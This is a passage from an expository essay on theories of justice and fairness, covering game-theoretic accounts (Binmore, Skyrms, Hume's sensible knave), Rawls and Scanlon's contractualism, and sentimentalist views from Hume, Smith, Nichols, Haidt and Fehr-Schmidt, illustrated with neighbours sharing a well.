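At a weight of 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. The threat is believable because once both neighbours are taking extra water, neither can gain by stopping alone.

Cooperation depends on nobody knowing which night will be the last. If self-interested neighbours knew, they would both cheat that night. They would then have no future cooperation to protect on the night before, so they would cheat then too, and so on back to the first night.

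A straightforward maximizer, in Gauthier's sense, can follow the grim strategy without changing his character. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, therefore dismisses attempts to show that cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is rational. He finds it no more paradoxical that rational players fail to cooperate in that game than that a strong swimmer drowns with his feet in concrete. If human life were such a game, he argues, we would never have evolved as social animals.

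### Too many equilibria

In the early 1950s several game theorists independently worked out a general result, now known as the *folk theorem*. Roughly, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if it gives every player more than his *minimax payoff* on average, provided the players are patient enough and can see what the others do. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can hold him to if he responds as well as he can. At the well this is 1, because a neighbour who expects the other to cheat can cheat too.

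This supports exploitation as much as cooperation. Suppose A takes extra water every second night and B puts up with it, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern would start a permanent feud, B does better to submit, since a feud would give him only 1. Neither neighbour can gain by departing from the pattern if both give the next round a weight of about 0.85 or more.

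So self-interest can explain why the neighbours keep whatever rule they have, but not why they have that rule rather than another. Hume similarly thought that society needs stable possession, but that it is "pretty indifferent" who gets what, and that people often settle the matter on frivolous grounds. His most obvious example of such grounds is present possession.

### Binmore's original position

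Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved as a way for people to choose among these equilibria. The French drive on the right and the Japanese on the left, and either rule is far better than none. Our foraging ancestors faced the same kind of problem when they shared food, and they had no leaders to settle it.

Binmore begins with vampire bats. A bat that finds no blood for several nights will die, so hungry bats beg from their roostmates, who sometimes share. Even unrelated bats share, because a bat is more likely to help one that has helped it before. In effect, the bats insure each other against hunger without contracts or courts.

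Two human foragers, Adam and Eve, could do the same. Neither knows who will come home with food tomorrow, so each has a selfish reason to care how much the unlucky one gets. Binmore thinks their situation closely resembles John Rawls's *original position*, in which people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it.

The obvious difference is that Adam may really turn out to be unlucky, but he can't turn out to be Eve. Binmore suggests that evolution crossed this gap in small steps. Animals already give weight to their relatives' interests, counting a full cousin's at an eighth of their own. Early humans then treated some outsiders as honorary family, and got used to weighing a stranger's gains against their own. He offers this as a guess, and it seems hard to check directly.

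Comparing different people's gains requires a rate of exchange. Binmore calls the numbers that set this rate *social indices*, and thinks people pick them up by imitating those they admire. On his theory, a division is fair when each person's gain is proportional to their index. If the village gives the older household an index of 2 and the younger an index of 1, the older household gets two thirds of the water. The method is the same everywhere, but the indices vary with culture, much as languages differ but share a deep structure.

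Rawls assumed that a natural duty would hold people to the deal he had imagined. The economist John Harsanyi, who had a similar idea, relied on a moral commitment instead. Binmore says we are not entitled to invent such duties or commitments. Police and judges can't solve the problem of enforcement either, since they are players too and have interests of their own.

This changes what people would agree to. Suppose one rule gives 10 to one person and 1 to the other, while a second gives 5 to each. People who didn't know which person they would be, and who wanted the highest average payoff, would choose the first rule, because its average is 5.5. An outside power could hold the loser to that rule. Without one, the loser can ask for a new draw to decide who gets the 10. Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, notes that Binmore's bargainers have this right. Under the equal rule, neither person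 has a reason to ask for a new draw.

Once a norm is in place, ordinary people enforce it, usually without noticing. They greet an offender more coolly or look away. In foraging societies, the group then laughs at offenders and boycotts them, and expels them only as a last resort. Binmore thinks foragers share mostly because the others would punish them if they didn't, not because they are nice. They hide food when they think they can get away with it.

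Binmore limits the theory to small problems people solve every day without thinking, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. Our sense of fairness did not evolve for designing a state. Reformers can try to extend it to larger matters, but he warns that people will reject terms that look unfair by the standards they already use.

People may not need the original position even for small problems. Sugden gives the example of two drivers who meet at a crossroads. In his experience the first to arrive goes first, and he follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it. He doesn't imagine being the other driver and work out a bargain. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and to apply elsewhere, and people came to see breaches as unfair because they relied on it.

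Binmore replies that he too thinks norms usually develop gradually, but he considers fairness norms special and thinks Rawls and Harsanyi had found something real about them. His theory at least predicts that, in all well-established societies, the fairness norms people actually use will respond in the same way to changes in need, ability, effort and social status. If this is true, he has an argument that Sugden's crossroads example doesn't address, but otherwise Sugden's simpler account is enough.

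### Skyrms's cake

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who shares Sugden's doubts that fairness norms are special, built a model without an original position. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), pairs of players meet at random and each demands a share of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the cake, both get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. The simplest version allows only three demands, and the table shows what a player gets.

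| Player's demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **1/2** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **2/3** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Demands that do better than average become more common. The players don't need to reason, because the process could be natural selection or people copying their more successful neighbours.

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half, and a newcomer does worse by demanding either more or less. But a population can also get stuck with half its members demanding a third and the other half demanding two thirds. Each type averages a third. A newcomer who demands half gets it only when he meets someone who demands a third, so he averages a quarter and dies out. This population wastes a lot of cake, since two players who both demand two thirds get nothing.

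In simulations with a cake of ten slices and random starting mixtures, equal division took over about 62% of the time. It becomes more likely if players tend to meet their own type. Suppose a fraction *e* of meetings are with one's own type and the rest are random. In the three-demand version, once *e* exceeds 1/6, newcomers who demand half do better than everyone else in the divided population, so they can spread.

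The model produces an impressive amount of fairness from few assumptions, but it treats all the players as interchangeable, which most people are not when they meet. If players could tell older households from younger ones, the older could always demand two thirds and the younger a third. They would waste nothing, and neither could gain by changing its demand alone. Skyrms's process explains why equal shares are common among people with nothing to tell them apart.

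### The sensible knave

Repetition keeps people honest only if someone is likely to notice when they cheat. In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, Hume raises this problem through the "sensible knave", who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". The knave agrees that society needs property but doesn't think that one unnoticed theft will destroy society.

The earlier calculation can be extended to show when stealing is in his interest. Let *m* be the chance that the other neighbour notices a theft, and suppose that cooperation continues if she doesn't. Honesty is then in his interest only when δ ≥ 1/(1 + *m*). If theft is certain to be noticed, the threshold is 0.5, as before. But a neighbour who puts a weight of 0.8 on the next round gains more by stealing on any night when the chance of discovery is below 25%.

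Hume admits that it will be "a little difficult" to convince anyone who thinks the knave needs an answer. He points out that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. This is a sensible warning for most would-be knaves, who probably overrate their self-control, but a disciplined one can ignore it. Hume also says that an honest person's peace of mind is worth more than the "toys and gewgaws" a cheat can buy. That may well be true for someone with a conscience, but it gives the knave, who has none, no reason to be honest.

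Queloz (2021), in *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences*, argues that Hume never thought we owed the knave an argument. Hume considers the knave immoral, not irrational. Queloz adds that, on Hume's account, self-interest explains why the convention of justice arose but can't sustain it in a large society, where strangers may meet only once and free riding is easy. People have to start caring about justice for its own sake. If so, self-interest explains only how justice began, and large societies survive because most of their members act justly even when they could gain by cheating.

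Secret cheating is less of a problem for Binmore, since an equilibrium can survive a fair amount of it as long as people catch enough. This explains well why the norm lasts, but it gives the neighbour at the unwatched well no reason not to cheat.

### Whether an equilibrium justifies anything

If one family takes three quarters of the water because its grandfather won a fight, that too can be an equilibrium, as long as the other family would lose more in a feud. The other family then has a reason to accept the smaller share, but it is the kind of reason people have for handing their wallet to a robber.

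Binmore mostly accepts this. He describes his theory as an attempt to explain how fairness norms work, and says that a society's social indices will reflect who holds power in it. He doesn't think philosophers have any higher standard to offer. People who dislike the present arrangement can get together and push for another equilibrium simply because they want it.

Binmore asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle believed that some people were natural slaves. He may be right about the political timing. But the slaves surely had a complaint whether or not anyone was ready to listen, and on Binmore's view that complaint is only a wish for things to be different.

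Hume offers more of a justification, arguing that everyone gains from rules of property because society would collapse without them. This gives both families a reason to prefer some rule to none. It doesn't help them choose between an equal split and a three-to-one split, since both are better than a feud and each family does better under a different one.

Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, thinks it is a mistake to read Hume as valuing justice because it serves self-interest. On Cruise's reading, just conventions solve important shared problems in a way that people would approve of from a "General Point of View", which sets aside their own position. A three-quarters split could fail that test no matter how stable it was. But a family that gives up water because the split fails that test is no longer acting out of self-interest.

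## Rawls and Scanlon: principles that can be justified to everyone

John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon build a motive other than self-interest into morality from the start. They still use the idea of agreement, but they ask what people could agree to if they wanted terms they could justify to one another.

### The veil of ignorance

The original position, which Binmore adapted, comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The people in it choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own wealth, talents, race, religion or life plans. Each person wants as much as possible of what is useful for almost any plan, such as income and liberty, and takes no interest in how the others fare.

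So far this resembles Gauthier's bargain, except that nobody behind the veil has anything to bargain with. The older household can't hold out for two thirds of the water if it doesn't know it is the older one. Nor would anyone agree to let the stronger household pull down the weaker one's shrine, since that shrine might be their own.

Real people know who they are, and a strong man has no self-interested reason to ignore his strength. Rawls thinks he should ignore it because strength and luck of birth shouldn't decide the terms on which people live together. The veil of ignorance represents that moral judgement, and the parties' self-interest is only a way of working out what follows from it. Contractarians have trouble showing that self-interest requires a symmetrical starting point, but Rawls doesn't have to show this because he openly assumes the symmetry on moral grounds.

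### Maximin and average utility

The veil doesn't determine how cautious the parties should be. Suppose they must choose between two distributions of yearly income, and each will end up in the poorest, middle or richest third of the population.

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| **Poorest third** | 10,000 | 22,500 |
| **Middle third** | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| **Richest third** | 160,000 | 62,500 |
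| **Average income** | 70,000 | 41,667 |
| **Average utility (square root of income)** | 233 | 200 |

The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. That is B, where the poorest get 22,500 instead of 10,000. John Harsanyi thought people should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and pick the distribution with the highest average utility. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to a person. If it is the square root of income, he would choose A.

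With square-root utility, an extra 1,000 is already worth more to the poor than to the rich. If the value of extra money falls more steeply as income rises, the answer can change. With a utility of −1/income, for example, B has the higher average. So Harsanyi's rule can favour the poor too, if poverty is bad enough for the people in it.

Under maximin, only the position of the worst-off counts. It therefore ranks a distribution that pays everybody 22,501 above B, even though choosing it would cut average income by almost half to raise the income of the poorest by 1. Harsanyi objected that a New Yorker who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the flight there might crash.

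Rawls thought the rule suited choices in which people can't estimate the odds, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and might end up in a position they couldn't accept if they followed another rule. He believed that choosing a society's basic institutions met these conditions, but he didn't recommend the rule for everyday decisions.

Not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are equal, so Harsanyi's equal chances may look like a guess. He can reply that they express the requirement that everybody count the same. Rawls's claim that the parties would care little about gains above the minimum is harder to defend, since they don't know what they will want. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what impartiality requires, and asking what a self-interested person would choose can't settle that.

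### The rational and the reasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguishes between being *rational*, which means pursuing your own ends effectively, and being *reasonable*, which means being willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do. Suppose one neighbour has a month's water in storage and demands four fifths of the water from a well they share. His demand may be rational, given his strong bargaining position, and still be unreasonable.

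In the original position, the parties' pursuit of their own advantage represents the rational, and the veil of ignorance represents the reasonable. Rawls wrote in 1971 that the theory of justice was part of the theory of rational choice, but in 1985 he withdrew that claim as an error. He also came to insist that it is impossible to derive the reasonable from the rational, which is roughly what Gauthier had tried to do.

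### Scanlon's test

Scanlon does not use the veil. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that Rawls's parties consider other people's reasons only because they might turn out to be those people, and he has questioned whether this captures the idea of justifying something to others. If someone in the poorest third under distribution A complains, Harsanyi can tell her that the gamble was a good one. She can answer that she never gambled and wants to know what justifies her position now.

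On Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The people judging these principles are themselves looking for ones that others could not reasonably reject, so they have to consider one another's objections.

The test gives B a different answer from the one Hobbes gave the Foole. A has dug her week of silt, and B would like to skip his. A can object to a principle that allows people to break their word whenever they benefit from it, because nobody could then rely on a promise. B can object to a stricter principle because he doesn't enjoy digging, but he could have avoided the digging by not promising. His objection is weaker, so he acts wrongly if he stays at home, even if nobody finds out. He would have a better case if he had to carry a sick child to the doctor that day, since the child could reasonably reject a principle that allowed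 no exceptions.

Scanlon thinks morality rests on facts about what people have reason to accept or reject. He somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* instead treats the lack of rejection, rather than the reasons behind it, as what justifies a principle in his theory.

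### What counts as a reason for rejection

A reason for rejecting a principle has to be *personal*, meaning it is about how living under the principle would affect someone's own life. Anyone in the same position must also have that reason, so nobody can veto a rule because of a private quirk. The harm need not come from any single act, because people also have reason to want security, such as confidence that their neighbours will stay out of their houses.

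Scanlon appeals to security in his reply to Derek Parfit, who argued that the test demands too much. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White's objection to a principle that lets Grey keep the organ looks stronger than Grey's objection to giving it up. But Scanlon points out that if people had to hand over organs whenever someone else would benefit more, White couldn't count on keeping Grey's organ either. He thinks this weakens White's objection so much that it isn't enough to reject the principle, though he allows that others may disagree.

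Scanlon has had more trouble explaining when the number of people affected should matter. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he weighed each person's objection against only the strongest single objection on the other side. On this view, a technician in great pain at a television station should be rescued even if that interrupts a match for a huge audience. But the view also makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers stranded on one rock instead of one stranger on another.

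Scanlon now calls that method a mistake. The lone stranger has to consider the reasons of all five others when deciding whether to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save them. One of their lives counterbalances his, and four remain. But many small objections still can't add up to a ground for *rejecting* a principle, because no one person has the combined objection. So the television viewers can't pool their disappointment to reject a principle that requires rescuing the technician.

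Adams (2001) raises a different difficulty. Two or more complete sets of moral principles may be reasonable. If so, someone could apparently reject each set in favour of another, and no set would pass the test. At the well, one household might argue sensibly for equal shares per house, and the other for equal shares per person.

Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices gives him a partial answer. If people need some practice to avoid a bad result, and they already widely accept one that is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome, it is wrong to break it. So where the village already divides water by household, taking more than a household's share is wrong, even if a division by person would have been just as good. If there is no practice yet, the neighbours should help to establish one. Hume and Binmore also accept that history determines which of several workable rules people follow,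 but Scanlon adds that the rule must be fair. A three-quarters share that a grandfather first took by force would presumably fail that condition.

### The wish to justify oneself

In his first paper on contractualism (1982), Scanlon traced moral motivation to a desire to be able to justify oneself to others. B may want to skip the digging, but he may also not want to face A without an excuse she could accept.

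This raised the awkward question of whether B would have any reason to keep his word if he lacked the desire. In an interview, *The path to What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon says he avoided the question for about ten years. Then, one summer in the early 1990s, he read Bernard Williams's argument that a person's reasons depend on what he already cares about, along with the replies to it, and found each side convincing in turn. One Monday he started writing a "confession" of what he actually thought. He expected to conclude that many reasons depend on desires, but by Tuesday he had convinced himself that none do.

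Scanlon argues that wanting something already involves seeing a reason for it. A thirsty man sees the fact that water would relieve his thirst as a reason to drink. That fact is his reason, and his desire is only the fact seeming to him to be a reason. Such seemings can be mistaken, since people often want things they have no reason to want. So a person has a reason to care whether he can justify himself to others, whether or not he feels any wish to.

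The wish to justify oneself still looks like a moral sentiment, since people feel it and it moves them to act morally. Scanlon doesn't have to deny this, because he rejects a sharp division between reason and emotion. An angry man, for example, sees the fact that something would displease his enemy as a reason to do it, though it is often a poor one. The wish can therefore be both a feeling and a response to reasons, but on Scanlon's view the feeling doesn't create the reason.

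His change of mind also affects what the theory can explain. A desire to justify themselves would help explain why some people take only half the water, whereas a reason to justify themselves applies to everyone but leaves open how many people act on it. Scanlon also worries that people might care about justifying themselves by some other standard. A neighbour might be satisfied if he could defend his share by citing scripture, for example, so Scanlon accepts that he needs to explain why people should care about his own kind of justification.

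### Someone who doesn't care

A contractarian will say that none of this helps with the Foole, who doesn't care whether A can accept his excuses. Gauthier at least tried to show the Foole that he would gain by being honest.

Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, replies that an answer of Gauthier's kind would change the subject. He describes a dilemma in answering the question "Why be moral?" Saying that people should be moral because immorality is wrong is circular, but telling them that honesty will make them rich is "more like a bribe" and fails to give morality the importance people think it has. He also doesn't think a philosophical argument has to convert every opponent, since its main purpose is to help us make up our own minds.

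The contractualist can add that the Foole's act may be wrong even if he has nothing to gain by acting justly. Whether it is wrong depends on the objections of the people it affects, and his indifference doesn't weaken A's objection.

Scanlon thinks his rivals give too little weight to such objections. He mostly discusses Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher who held that a moral rule must be one that every person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer to having no rule. Under this test, a single person who thinks the needy are undeserving could block a duty to help them. Scanlon questions whether this respects the people who need the help. He says that in Gauthier's theory, too, other people's reasons matter to someone only if he cares about those people or their behaviour affects him.

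This is a good reply to the charge that an indifferent man escapes the theory, but it doesn't establish that he has a reason to change. Scanlon believes the man has one, but Williams would say he does only if it connects with something he already cares about. Nicholas Southwood has complained that Scanlon's answer isn't fundamental enough. Scanlon replies that he doesn't see how to go deeper than claims about reasons, which he calls "bedrock" and then, less confidently, "shifting sand". The Foole will not be persuaded, but he also had an answer to Gauthier, at least if he could hide his character.

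### Whether "reasonable" is already a moral word

People often use "unreasonable" to mean giving too little weight to others' interests. If Scanlon uses the word in that sense, his test is circular, because we would have to know what people owe each other before applying it.

Scanlon says he uses "reasonable" in a more general sense, in which it is reasonable to do what one has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. A juror who refuses to believe clear evidence is unreasonable in this sense, but calling her unreasonable isn't a moral criticism. In Scanlon's test, the considerations are people's personal reasons, and similar reasons count equally no matter who has them.

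He admits that counting them equally is a moral condition, and defends it as an appealing way to live with others. Defending it by saying that people are entitled to equal treatment would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain what rights are and why they matter. For the same reason, he can't say that Grey may keep his organ because he has a right to it.

This answers the objection to the word, but judgements about which reasons are sufficient remain a problem. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how to weigh secure possession of one's body against extra years of life, so it is odd to explain the first by the second. Scanlon also concedes that whether the viewers' enjoyment counts at all against the technician's pain is broadly a moral question, and that this weakens his theory as an explanation. He responds by asking what the alternative would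 be. Someone who says that Grey simply has a right to his organ must still explain to White, who needs it, why that right should matter.

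## The sentimentalist account: sympathy, resentment and dislike of inequality

Sentimentalists think morality rests on feelings such as anger at a wrong done to someone else. A villager with his own spring has no stake in how two neighbours share their well, but he will probably be angry if he hears that one has been stealing from the other. He may worry that the thief will come for his spring next. However, people also get angry about thefts they read of in history books, though those thieves are dead and can't threaten them.

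### Hume on sympathy

Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the way feelings pass from one person to another. Shmidt (2014), in *The "Progress of the Sentiments" in Hume's Political Philosophy*, says we would now call this empathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a late section of the *Treatise*, Hume compares people to "strings equally wound up", where the motion of one spreads to the rest. We can only infer another person's feeling, for example from their face or voice, but our idea of it becomes so lively that we start to have the feeling ourselves. We can also infer a feeling from its causes. Hume says that watching the preparations for an operation, with the irons heating and the patient waiting, would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

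In Hume's account, moral approval comes from sympathy. When a generous woman pleases the people she helps, an onlooker shares their pleasure and then takes pleasure in the thought of her character, and this second pleasure is his approval of her.

Justice is a harder case, since its benefit comes from the practice as a whole and our sympathy has to extend to everyone who benefits. Hume says that particular things move the imagination more than general ones. So when a judge has to take from a poor man and give to a rich one, it isn't obvious why sympathy for everyone who benefits should outweigh pity for the poor man in the courtroom.

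Sympathy also varies in ways that moral judgement doesn't. We feel more for friends than for strangers, and more for our countrymen than for foreigners, yet Hume says we approve of the same qualities in China as in England. He explains this by saying that we correct for our position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't conclude that it is less beautiful. Similarly, a man may love his loyal servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without thinking the servant the better man.

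We make the correction by setting aside our own interests and sympathising with the people who deal with the person we are judging. If A has been stealing water, her brother will be inclined to excuse her. To take the common point of view, he has to consider how her behaviour affects B's household and ignore that he drinks some of the water himself.

People take up this point of view because they couldn't otherwise talk to one another about character. The brother would call A clever, B would call her a thief, and both might change their minds if they changed houses. This is a good reason to want a shared standard, but it is one of convenience, and Binmore could accept it without believing much in sympathy. Hume also admits that our feelings often don't follow the correction and that sometimes we correct only our language, so the brother may sincerely say that A did wrong and still not care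 much.

### Smith on resentment

Adam Smith put more weight on resentment than Hume did. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he asks whether an *impartial spectator*, someone with no connection to either side, could "go along with" a person's feelings after imagining himself in that person's place. Such a spectator would share B's anger at the theft of his water, but not any wish to burn down A's house over one bucket.

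In the race for wealth, Smith says, a man may run as hard as he can to beat his competitors, and spectators will forgive him for caring most about his own success. But if he knocks a competitor down, they side with the fallen man, because the runner has broken the rules of "fair play" and is no better than the person he pushed.

Smith's account explains why justice differs from kindness. Resentment is a response to real harm, so people approve of using force to prevent or punish injustice. Someone who refuses to help a friend who once helped him is contemptible, but he has harmed nobody, and Smith thinks it would be even worse to force him to be grateful. We can often satisfy all the rules of justice by "sitting still and doing nothing". B may therefore use force to stop A from stealing his water, but not to make her share hers.

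This fits ordinary reactions well, but it doesn't settle who should have what. Smith considers theft worse than breach of contract because losing something we possess is worse than not getting something we expected. If one family has always taken three quarters of the water, cutting its share to half will feel like theft to that family. The other family may resent the old division just as much, and the spectator needs some idea of a fair share before he can choose between them.

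Smith argues that people want injustice punished because of what was done to the victim, not because they have thought about what society needs. "All men, even the most stupid and unthinking, abhor fraud, perfidy, and injustice," he writes, though few have considered whether society could survive without justice. He compares our wish to see a murderer punished to the reaction of a man with a thousand guineas who has one stolen. The man pursues the thief to get that guinea back, and isn't thinking about the safety of his whole fortune.

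Smith supports this by comparing how people react to two executions. An army may put a sentinel to death for falling asleep on watch, because his carelessness could have got everyone killed. Smith accepts that this may be necessary and even just, but a humane person has to force himself to agree to it and would be glad to see the man escape. The same person would be furious if a murderer escaped. If both reactions came from concern for the public, they should be more alike. Smith adds that people hope some crimes will be punished after death, when the punishment can't deter anyone.

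Smith does give public utility a smaller role. We appeal to it to keep our resolve when we start to pity a condemned man, and to argue with people who mock morality. He also grants that society could survive without affection, on "a mercenary exchange of good offices", as it does among merchants. But it could not survive if people were always ready to injure each other, and he thinks nature gave us resentment and remorse to prevent that. Resentment can protect society even though the angry person isn't thinking about society, just as the wheels of a watch tell the time without intending to.

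None of this clearly refutes Hume. Collison (2017), in *Parents, Politicians, and the Public*, points out that Hume himself called the public interest a motive "too remote and too sublime" to move most people. Collison adds that Hume was trying to explain how people came to feel so strongly about property at all, since a rich man who loses a guinea suffers no bodily harm. Smith's examples don't explain this. Smith better describes what an angry person has in mind, but he needs something like Hume's conventions to explain why taking a coin counts as an injury.

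Hume and Smith also differ over whose resentment counts. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, discusses a passage in the *Enquiry* where Hume says we owe justice only to those who can make us feel the effects of their resentment. Smith's spectator can resent an injury on the victim's behalf, even if the victim is powerless or very unpleasant.

### Nichols and Haidt

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Norms with feeling* (2002) that judging an act morally wrong depends on both knowing a rule against it and having an emotional response to acts of that kind. The rule is necessary because many upsetting events, such as a child's fall from a tree, aren't wrongs. The feeling gives the rule its special force. People usually treat a moral rule as more serious than a convention, and as binding even if someone in authority suspends it. Nichols found in experiments that they treat rules against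 disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, in the same way, although these are only table manners.

Nichols also thinks feelings help rules to last. For *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), he took rules from *On Good Manners for Boys*, a sixteenth-century guide by the Dutch scholar Erasmus. According to Morin's *When does psychology drive culture?* (2011), one group of coders marked which rules forbade something disgusting, and another marked which were still part of the manners they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not. Nichols's explanation is that people remember emotional material better, so they are more likely to enforce these rules and pass them on.

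Morin thinks the effect may appear only over centuries, and only where a rule passes through many people, none of whom reaches a large audience. A few years after Erasmus's book came out, his fame would probably have mattered more than anyone's disgust. The study also covers only one book of manners. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Nichols extends the idea to rules against harming people, which is somewhat plausible, and a rule against cheating that makes people angry might well outlast one that doesn't. But many fairness norms arouse little feeling. Sinclair, in a review of the book, objects that plenty of people judge tax avoidance wrong without being disgusted by it. Nichols can reply, as Metapsychology's review explains, that people don't feel such breaches to be especially wrong. That protects his theory, but it gives feelings a smaller role in large societies, where much of the sharing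 happens through taxes.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues more broadly, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement it is supposed to support. A person hears about an act, has an immediate intuition that it is wrong, and then looks for reasons, mostly to persuade other people. In his best-known example, a brother and sister sleep together once, using contraception, and come to no harm. People say at once that this was wrong, and many still say so after they run out of reasons. Haidt allows that people can reason their way to a different judgement, but he thinks they rarely do.

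Later work has weakened some of the evidence. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people don't believe the story's claim that nobody was harmed, so they still have a reason for their verdict. Other support came from experiments in which an irrelevant source of disgust, such as a foul smell, seemed to make moral judgements harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reviewed these experiments, also in 2015, and found at most a small effect, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

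In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine raises a different problem, that a quick judgement can be the product of earlier reasoning. A man who argued himself out of a prejudice at twenty may see the right answer immediately at forty. If so, the speed of a judgement shows little about where it came from.

Even if Haidt is right about how people arrive at their views, that doesn't refute Gauthier, who was mainly trying to justify honesty.

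### Fehr and Schmidt's utility function

Economists have turned part of the sentimentalist view into a formula. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suggested that some people have *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal outcomes that they will pay to avoid. If a person gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, the person's utility is

*x* − α(*y* − *x*) when he is behind

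*x* − β(*x* − *y*) when he is ahead

The weight α measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, loosely called envy, and β measures how much he minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α. They also assumed that β is less than 1, since otherwise people would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead.

In the ultimatum game, suppose a responder is offered a share *s* of the money, where *s* is less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − *s*, so the gap between them is 1 − 2*s*. Accepting gives the responder a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which gives him 0. He therefore rejects any share below

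α/(1 + 2α)

If α is 1, he rejects anything less than a third. He never rejects an equal split, however envious he is, because the threshold approaches a half as α rises but never reaches it.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed the mix of responders in the first two columns of the table because it roughly fits the results of earlier ultimatum experiments. The last column shows what a proposer who cares only about money would earn on average by offering each threshold share, if responders accept when indifferent.

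| α | Proportion of responders | Lowest share they accept | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 30% | 0 | 0.30 |
| **0.5** | 30% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| **1** | 30% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| **4** | 10% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The selfish proposer does best by offering a third. He doesn't care about fairness, but enough other people do that a reasonably generous offer earns him more. Where such sentiments are common, self-interest can produce much of the same behaviour.

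Economists treat inequity aversion as a preference, like a taste for coffee, because this lets them keep the rest of their theory. They can still model people as maximizing utility and use the usual methods to find equilibria. They don't have to decide whether a responder feels envy or indignation, since they can estimate α from his choices alone. But a person with these preferences is no longer self-interested in Gauthier's sense, because he cares how much the other player gets.

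The formula doesn't explain where the weights come from, or why people would compare money rather than need or effort. It also depends only on the final amounts. A responder offered a fifth gets the same utility from it whether the proposer was greedy or chose the division at random, though Smith would expect him to resent only the greedy proposer. In the dictator game, each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a person with β above 0.5 gives half and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. The simple formula can explain a gift of a fifth only if β is exactly 0.5, in which case the giver is indifferent between all amounts up to half.

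### Sympathy's favourites

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that empathy is a poor guide to morality because it favours people who are close, familiar or attractive. Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were much more willing to move her ahead of other children, including some with a stronger claim.

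Prinz's complaint is about empathy rather than emotion in general. He holds in *Is Morality Innate?* (Prinz, 2007) that moral norms are grounded in emotions, so he can drop empathy and keep anger and guilt. Smith also saw that people sympathise unevenly. He says in the same book that mere poverty excites little compassion, whereas people pity a rich man who has lost his money so much that they rarely let him sink very far. A fairness norm based only on sympathy might therefore help people who have lost a fortune more than those who never had one.

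The usual reply is that sentimentalists never meant to rely on unregulated sympathy. Collison cites Antti Kauppinen, who argues against Prinz and Bloom that sufficiently regulated empathy is a good foundation for moral judgement. If a participant in Batson's experiment also imagined the other children's feelings, the girl would lose her advantage.

Smith goes further and doubts that sympathy is what restrains self-interest at all. He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow and then sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million strangers die to save the finger. Smith concludes that something stronger than "the soft power of humanity" restrains him: his conscience, which shows him how he would look to an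 impartial spectator, and his wish to be honourable.

This answer works well for people who are tempted to harm strangers, but it does less for strangers who need help. Smith thought it was pointless to worry about people we can neither help nor hurt, which was reasonable enough when news from China took months to arrive. Someone who can now send money abroad in a minute has to decide whether those people are still outside his concern, and the feelings of most people around him will put little pressure on him to help.

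### Unfair feelings

Feelings can also motivate unfairness directly. Disgust at the other household's rites may make the neighbour want to pull down their shrine. Morin describes children's games of imaginary contamination, such as "cooties" in the United States, in which players sometimes shun one or a few unlucky children as the supposed source of pollution. Nichols's finding makes this more worrying, because rules backed by disgust may last whether or not they are fair.

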